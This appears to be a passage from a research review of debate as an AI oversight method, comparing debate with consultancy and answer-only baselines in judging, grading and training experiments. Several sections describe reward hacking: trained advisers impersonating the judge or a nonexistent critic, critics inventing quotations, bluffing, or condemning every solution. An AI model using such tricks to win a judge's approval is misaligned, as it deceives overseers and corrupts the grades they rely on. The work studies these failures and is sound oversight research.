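| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either study. Its advantage was that it led judges to abandon far fewer correct answers, because a debater always defended them. A consultant that chose its own side and was usually right would argue against correct answers less often, so debate would have fewer of these errors to prevent.

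Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the October 2026 study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 in the main debate group.

The model judges began with far more knowledge than the human judges. The table gives the model judges' accuracy before and after debates when they judged without instructions about what to believe.

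| Judge | First answer | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 points |

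Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with a consultant, and the judge's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Debate was 6 points worse than this judge's first answers but 2 points better than consultancy, so the choice of baseline reverses the result, although the difference between the two protocols was not significant.

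The researchers' main explanation for the contrast with people is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate had less information to add and more correct answers to spoil. If people had started at Claude Sonnet 4's 85%, and debate had corrected the same share of their wrong answers and spoiled the same share of their right ones as before, the formula for the gain implies that their accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points. This estimate is rough, because a judge who knows an answer should be harder to mislead than one who guessed it.

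A high starting point can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 started at about the same level as Claude Sonnet 4, but debate corrected 43% of its mistakes and overturned only 1% of its correct answers. The three small open models had a different weakness, a bias toward whichever argument came first. Gemma answered correctly after 68% of debates when the correct side appeared first and after 27% when it appeared second.

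Carro and colleagues tried to give the models a more human starting point by instructing them to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. This lowered the accuracy of the five larger models' first answers to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, about as much as for people, but made little difference to the other three. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whatever belief it had been given. But a model told to believe something false still has the correct information, and it was also told to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. Its final answer may reflect which instruction it followed more than how well it judged the debate.

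The researchers suggest two other possible reasons for the contrast. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, while the small models may be too weak to follow their arguments. The models' lack of practice at judging debates may matter too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because people and models differ in too many ways.

Carro and colleagues didn't include open consultancy or report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen the correct statement, but the first answers of the weaker commercial models give some idea of how accurate a supervisor could have been with a single honest adviser. All five models were right about 85% of the time or more, so a person who accepted any one model's answers would have been over 25 percentage points more accurate than the people who read debates.

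## Grading a model's own code and logic answers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers prepared the possible answers and the judge picked one. But in training, a model usually writes its own answer, and someone has to grade it. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way to produce those grades. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. A second copy of the stronger model acted as critic. It was free to agree with the solution, unlike the opponent in Kenton and colleagues' open debates.

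The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, whose solutions have to pass hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver sees examples of how one grid turns into another and has to produce the result for a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every cell matches. The judge saw the whole problem for both kinds of task.

### The ladder of baselines

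| Condition | What the judge reads | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The problem | Solves it |
| Answer only | The problem and the proposer's solution | Grades the solution |
| Open consultancy | The same, plus the proposer's defence of the solution | Grades the solution |
| One critique | The problem, the solution and the critic's first assessment | Grades the solution |
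| Debate | The same, plus further speeches from both sides | Grades the solution |

Open consultancy is the main baseline. The researchers reused the same solutions across nearly all grading conditions, so differences in scores mostly reflect what the judge read besides the solutions.

Direct answering isn't comparable with the other conditions here, because the judge has to solve the problem rather than grade a solution. In the multiple-choice experiments, judges with and without help chose between answers to the same question. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles when answering directly, but it graded 76% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions correctly without reading any arguments (the answer-only condition) and 92% correctly after debates. Debate's gain would be 79 points over direct answering and 16 points over the answer-only condition.

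Most of that difference comes from the change of task. A solver has to produce an entire grid, but a grader who accepted every solution would be right 62.5% of the time, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved that share of the puzzles. A correct grade is also less useful than a correct answer, because a supervisor who rejects a faulty program still has no working program.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the code problems. A judge who accepted all its solutions would therefore have an accuracy of 73.7% without detecting a single error. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead, which scores the judge separately on correct and wrong solutions and averages the two scores:

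F1 for correct solutions = 2 × correct solutions accepted ÷ (all solutions accepted + all correct solutions),

F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × wrong solutions rejected ÷ (all solutions rejected + all wrong solutions).

If 737 of 1,000 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 73.7%. Its F1 score is 2 × 737 ÷ (1,000 + 737), or 0.85, for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, because it rejects nothing. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.42. The real judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had an accuracy of 80.5% in open consultancy, only about 7 points better than accepting everything. Its macro-F1 was 0.69, because it rejected about 39% of the wrong solutions.

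The post *When does debate help a weak judge* describes Claude Opus 4.5 as agreeing with every solution in open consultancy, which would give the model a macro-F1 of 0.378. But the published error rates imply that the model rejected about 14% of the solutions, and its measured macro-F1 was 0.615.

Julian Michael objected in a comment on the post that macro-F1 might favour debate. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges more agreeable, so it could score lower than debate even if neither helped the judge tell right from wrong. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) also notes that, among judges that guess at random, macro-F1 is highest for those that accept the same share of answers as are correct.

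The researchers replied by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted solutions as often as the judge in the larger Qwen pairing did. For these random judges, debate and consultancy differed by about 1 point, compared with 14 in the experiment. The researchers also reported balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. Assigned consultancy also weights the two equally, but it makes consultants defend answers they would otherwise reject. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure for choosing judges because it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are correct. In the paper's simulations, it picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy.

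For the larger Qwen pairing, debate beats open consultancy by 14.0 points in macro-F1, 14.3 in balanced accuracy and 7.6 in ordinary accuracy, which is the share of grades that are correct. The first two gains are larger because those metrics give more weight to wrong solutions, which are less common than correct ones. Elasky and colleagues think this weighting is appropriate for training, where accepting a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

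### Three gains and two null results

The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing. The gains in the last column come from unrounded scores.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Answer only | Open consultancy | One critique | Debate | Gain of debate over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +14.0 points |
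| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the two on logic are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. The 95% interval for the Opus pairing runs from 6 to 26 points. For the last two pairings, the researchers can rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones.

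Where debate helped, the main change from open consultancy was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The next table shows both kinds of error as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Wrongly accepted: answer only | Wrongly accepted: open consultancy | Wrongly accepted: debate | Wrongly rejected: answer only | Wrongly rejected: open consultancy | Wrongly rejected: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
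| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% | 10.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 7.5% |

These percentages understate the change because most solutions were correct. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of the wrong solutions in open consultancy and 33% after debates.

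For Claude Opus 4.5, debate reduced different kinds of error depending on the baseline. It lowered wrong acceptances by 9 points compared with open consultancy, but raised them by 2.5 points and lowered wrong rejections by 20 points compared with the answer-only condition. When it saw no explanation, this judge often rejected correct grids because it had inferred the wrong rule for the puzzle. The proposer's defence nearly eliminated those mistakes but also made wrong grids more convincing, an effect the critic mostly reversed.

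### A baseline that moves with the prompt

The gain of 14.0 points for the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to work through an example, distrust the proposer's defence, reject a solution only after finding an input on which it failed, and lean towards accepting when in doubt. These instructions sometimes led the judge to invent faults. In one debate, both sides had correctly described how a program worked, but the judge ruled that it would corrupt a list when an index was −1, even though the line above checked for that case.

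The researchers repeated the grading with a simpler prompt, and also with Qwen3.5-122B, the debaters' own model, as the judge.

| Judge | Prompt | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 points (not significant) |

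Debate's score varied by less than 1.5 points across the four combinations, while the consultancy baseline's score varied by almost 13. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that an artificially low baseline had inflated the original gain, and consider 7.3 points the better estimate for the smaller judge.

The simpler prompt must have raised the judge's score partly by helping it catch wrong solutions, perhaps because it no longer told the judge to accept when in doubt. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge* attributed the lower score under the original prompt to the judge rejecting too many correct solutions. However, the judge wrongly rejected only 3.5% of solutions in open consultancy, and removing all of those errors would have raised its score to about 0.73, below the 0.774 it reached with the simpler prompt.

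The simpler prompt, however, lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four grading conditions, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable format. Debate still made no significant difference for that pairing. The researchers did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so a weak baseline may have inflated the gains in those experiments too.

### When a critic helps

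Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic has to be better at grading the solution than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Both conditions hold in a code problem called "Construct a tree". The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The root's subtree contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the total must be at least 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. A judge who saw only the solution reran the supplied examples and accepted it. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

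In another case, gpt-oss-20B, acting as judge, ignored a valid objection. The critic warned that a program would fail when *n* was 0, where the correct output was 1. The program printed 4, but the judge claimed that it had a special rule for zero and accepted it with 99% confidence.

The five pairings fit the proposed conditions. We used the published error rates to score each critic's verdicts as if they were final grades. In the three successful pairings, the critics had macro-F1 scores of about 0.86 for Qwen, 0.90 for Gemini and 0.74 for Opus, at least 12 points above the answer-only judges. The gpt-oss critic scored about 0.73, which was worse than its answer-only judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was almost level with its judge.

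These critic scores are also close to the debate scores. In the three successful pairings, a supervisor could have skipped the judge and used the critic's verdict with little or no loss. That would mean trusting the stronger model to grade another copy of itself, which oversight is meant to avoid. But the close scores suggest that open consultancy is an incomplete baseline, since part of debate's gain may come from passing on a better grader's opinion.

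The evidence on whether judges checked that opinion is mixed. Claude Opus reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and found that judges in the three successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91% of debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure fell from 82% in open consultancy to 31% in debate. No human checked these labels, and a judge can write out a check without basing its verdict on it. *When does debate help a weak judge* suggests that judges are mostly rubber-stamping. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right but 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop may be because the problems critics get wrong are harder.

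Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis supported by five pairings. In every pairing, the judge and critic came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

Michael's more basic objection was that a critic who is free to agree is a grading aid, not an opponent. The researchers accepted that their debates were collaborative. The results therefore don't show how the protocol would perform against a proposer or critic that was trying to deceive the judge.

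### One critique or a second advocate

Replies added almost nothing, as in several earlier experiments. In the three successful pairings, the judge's verdict after a single critique matched its verdict after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. With Claude Opus, adding a critique to an existing solution and grading it cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.48 for open consultancy and $1.55 for a full debate. A single critique therefore beat the main baseline at about half the cost. This experiment did not include training, where replies might still be useful.

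The researchers added a second consultant on the code problems to check whether debate did better only because it used more computation. Each consultant wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the other's, and the judge graded both. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 was 0.695 with one consultant and 0.717 with two, a difference that could be due to chance. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, it fell from 0.694 with one consultant to 0.638 with two, a statistically significant drop.

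Two consultants who write their own solutions will often both be right or make the same mistake, unlike the advisers in Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy. The check therefore shows that more advocacy does not replace a critic, but it does not measure what an independent case for the opposite verdict would add. The single-critique condition comes closer to measuring that, although its critic could read the solution and was free to endorse it.

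### When the answer alone was enough

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with weaker models. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers usually worked at least as well as either protocol. In one code experiment, GPT-5-nano judged two solutions by GPT-5-mini. When both solutions were wrong, GPT-5-nano was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy.

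The February post suggested that two confident debaters made the judge believe at least one had to be right. In May, Elasky and colleagues instead blamed faulty grading of the code tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints. From 1 to 10 January is ten dates, but the test's answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them. A review found problems in 57% of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks. The researchers had used a partly corrected version in February, and switched to different code problems for the main experiments in May.

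The answer-only baseline matters again in the mathematics results added to *When does debate help a weak judge* in June. The scores in the table are macro-F1.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain over open consultancy | Gain over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +15.5 points | +4.9 points |
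| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +6.4 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +3.4 points | −5.0 points |

The researchers count the first two pairings as successes for debate. But in all three pairings, the proposer's defence made the judge worse at grading, and transcripts showed that it led judges to accept more wrong answers. Much of debate's gain over open consultancy, and all of it for gpt-oss, therefore came from undoing harm that a supervisor could have avoided by not showing the judge the defence.

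Michael's objection to macro-F1 is also stronger here than it was for code. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain over open consultancy is 15.5 points in macro-F1, but only 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in ordinary accuracy.

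## Training runs with and without a critic

Elasky and colleagues graded the work of models that didn't change during the experiment. In training, the model changes in response to the grades. If a judge accepts 40% of a model's wrong solutions, training reinforces those solutions, so the model learns to make the mistakes that the judge misses. The judge's error rate then rises even though the judge hasn't changed. A critic that adds little on fixed models could become valuable as the error rate rises, or the critic could itself learn to fool the judge.

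The natural baseline for debate is therefore another training run with the same model and judge but no critic. The outcome that matters also changes from the judge's accuracy to the accuracy of the model's own answers. In a blog post on their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training they discard all of the debate except the model's first answer.

### Anthropic's single-turn debates

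*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes Anthropic's debate training with models based on Claude 2. The work used hidden QuALITY stories and questions with two possible answers, 1,586 for training and 500 for testing.

In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater now wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The judge was in effect reading a double consultancy. But the debaters still competed during training, because each one's reward was the judge's log odds in favour of its answer. The judge trained at the same time on the correct answers. The baseline was a "blind" judge that trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments.

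| Judge's training step | Blind judge | Judge with arguments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2% | 73.1% | +5.9 points |
| 25 | 66.0% | 74.7% | +8.7 points |
| 50 | 67.0% | 77.7% | +10.7 points |

The blind judge was right far more often than chance. If Radhakrishnan had assumed 50% accuracy for an unassisted judge, the final gain would have appeared to be 28 points.

The gain grows because of the judge's training. Each row averages over the same collection of weak and strong debaters, so only the judge differs between rows. The debaters became better at winning, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues found such a link for debaters but not for consultants.

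The experiment had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether competing against an opponent made a difference. It did show that having an opponent doesn't stop debaters from exploiting the judge. In early runs with a fixed judge, debaters learned to begin the case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might seem correct "at first glance", a phrasing the judge favored. Training the judge alongside the debaters solved the problem, but this training requires questions with known answers.

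### An open consultant trained to convince

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues published the comparison that Anthropic's experiment had lacked. The adviser, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The adviser's reward was the share of votes in its favour. This method is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

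The researchers compared three arrangements. In the no-critic run (labelled A), the judge read the problem and the adviser's written solution. In debate (AB), a second copy of the model criticised the solution and earned the remaining share of the votes. A longer version (ABA) let the adviser reply. Another run, used as an upper bound, replaced the judge with a program that checked the final answer. The other runs used the correct answers only to measure progress.

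The no-critic run is effectively a trained open consultancy. The adviser picks its own answer, is told that the judge "must be convinced", and is rewarded for convincing the judge. This makes the run a stronger baseline for debate than assigned consultancy, because the adviser can learn to choose correct answers. Accuracy in the run rose from slightly below 67% to about 73% before it began to fall. The run doesn't settle the prediction in *Open consultancy*, because that prediction was about QuALITY and included a comparison with assigned sides.

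### Measuring reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. Let TP be the number of correct solutions accepted, TN wrong solutions rejected, FP wrong solutions accepted and FN correct solutions rejected. Then

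MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If *r* and *f* are again the rates of accepting correct and wrong solutions, *c* is the share of solutions that are correct and *a* is the share accepted, the formula becomes

MCC = (*r* − *f*) × √(*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ (*a*(1 − *a*))).

The researchers count a falling MCC as reward hacking. The next table illustrates such a fall with invented acceptance rates, assuming that 73% of solutions are correct throughout.

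| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (*r*) | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong solutions accepted (*f*) | 40% | 85% |
| Adviser's average reward | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Judge accuracy | 82% | 76% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The reward rises although the solutions are no better, and the MCC falls by half while the judge's accuracy drops by only 6 points. But the MCC can also fall when training is working, because the adviser stops making obvious mistakes and the ones that remain are harder to detect. A fall in the adviser's own accuracy is clearer evidence that training has gone wrong.

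### What the critic added

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily while the reward kept rising, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

The table compares debate's peak accuracy of 74.7%, measured on problems kept out of training, with three baselines.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Gain of debate training |
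|---|---|---|
| Judge model solving the problems itself | 66.7% | +8.0 points |
| No-critic run, at its peak | 72.6% | +2.1 points |
| Training on the correct answers, at its peak | 77.3% | −2.6 points |

Most of the improvement over the judge's own ability therefore came from training against the judge, and the critic added about 2 points, which closed 45% of the gap between the no-critic run and the ceiling. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

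Comparing peaks favors the no-critic run because it assumes the supervisor knows when to stop training, and a supervisor without correct answers can't tell when the run has peaked. For this reason, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak. They plot the later decline but tabulate only the peaks. If a supervisor has a few hundred problems with known answers, stopping a no-critic run early is a realistic alternative, and debate's advantage over it is small.

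The adviser's tricks in the no-critic run were also crude. It inserted comments impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one published example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for the remaining typing. The adviser answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct count is 704, because the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. The adviser also wrote that the critic "can't find flaws", although this run had no critic, and the judge accepted the solution.

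Anyone who read a few of these solutions would notice the impersonation. A no-critic run that penalised it would be a harder baseline to beat, unless the adviser found subtler tricks. The researchers did try two other ways of improving training without a critic. Asking for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Showing the judge two independent solutions and asking for the better one led to even faster reward hacking.

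However, the runs differed in more than the critic. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its value in the no-critic run. In the debate run, only about half of each batch trained the adviser's solutions. An adviser trained this slowly without a critic would also have taken longer to learn its tricks, so slower training may explain part of debate's stability. Slower training could even have raised the peak. A no-critic run at the lower learning rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

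### Invented quotations and a weaker judge

The critic helped only when its critiques had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, it wrote long critiques, won on almost every problem and caused the adviser's accuracy to collapse. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, with similar results, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one particular limit. But a short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

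Within those limits, some critiques were useful. In one problem, the adviser had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and chose a boundary value that no such numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out, and the judge rejected the solution. In a problem about a geometric sequence, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it.

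The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed this judge. The critic routinely attributed to the adviser quotations that were not in the solution, or claimed that the adviser had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals.

With the weakened judge, adding a critique and then a rebuttal improved both the adviser's answers and the judge's verdicts at each step. An adviser trained with the weakened judge and both turns was almost as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critique alone. With the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had made no difference. The rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations, but the weakened judge's verdicts addressed the mathematics again once rebuttals were added. This ranking of the protocols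 has the same weakness as the main result, because each added turn also reduces the share of training spent on solutions.

Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the adviser's first answer improves. Their results give this some support. With the weakened judge, an adviser and critic both told to mislead it reached roughly the same peak accuracy as a pair with ordinary instructions. But the invented quotations look avoidable, because the simple program that marked genuine quotations for the judge on the QuALITY stories would also work on a written solution.

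### Better answers from a worse judge

A smaller experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), reported in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, shows more clearly how answers can improve while the judge gets worse. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult school-competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They expected their no-critic run, which they call "Consultancy", to have the lowest accuracy. Accuracy rose in all the runs, and debate did finish between Consultancy and training on the correct answers.

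Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version, the critic spoke twice. It first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the adviser could no longer reply.

The training method helps explain why this did so little harm. It compares several answers to the same problem and rewards each one relative to their average, so training depends on the difference *r* − *f*. Suppose 70% of answers are correct and a harsh critic lowers *r* from 0.9 to 0.5 and *f* from 0.5 to 0.1. The judge's accuracy drops from 78% to 62%, but a correct answer still earns 0.4 more than a wrong one. Someone who measured only judge accuracy would conclude that this critic was harmful.

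Wells and colleagues caution that they ran each protocol with a single random seed and spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy. They also caution that the protocols were hard to tell apart when the judge was as capable as the debaters, because that judge graded almost perfectly from the start.

### A critic that doesn't train

Both experiments trained the critic together with the adviser. Keeping the critic fixed takes less compute and provides another baseline. In preliminary runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic and adviser must train together.

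Arcadia Alignment imitated training with selection, which takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, formal proofs and grid puzzles, and the researchers favoured those that a weaker judge rated highly. On the coding problems, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a fixed critic removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no significant difference. On the coding problems and puzzles, solutions selected with a critic were more accurate than those from an adviser given as much extra thinking as the whole debate used, but the extra thinking worked better on the formal proofs.

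The disagreement may come from the difference between selection and training. Selection treats each problem separately, so it can't teach a model a trick that works across problems. Training can, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that tricks for convincing a judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic might work under selection but fail under training.

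*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, an image-recognition experiment, adds a baseline with no advisers. In its debates, two agents take turns showing a judge small parts of an image, each defending its own label. With a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agents became more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed level. But debate was barely more accurate than the no-adviser baseline, which combines the judge's guesses from random parts of the image. A comparison with consultancy alone would therefore have overstated how much debate helped the judge.
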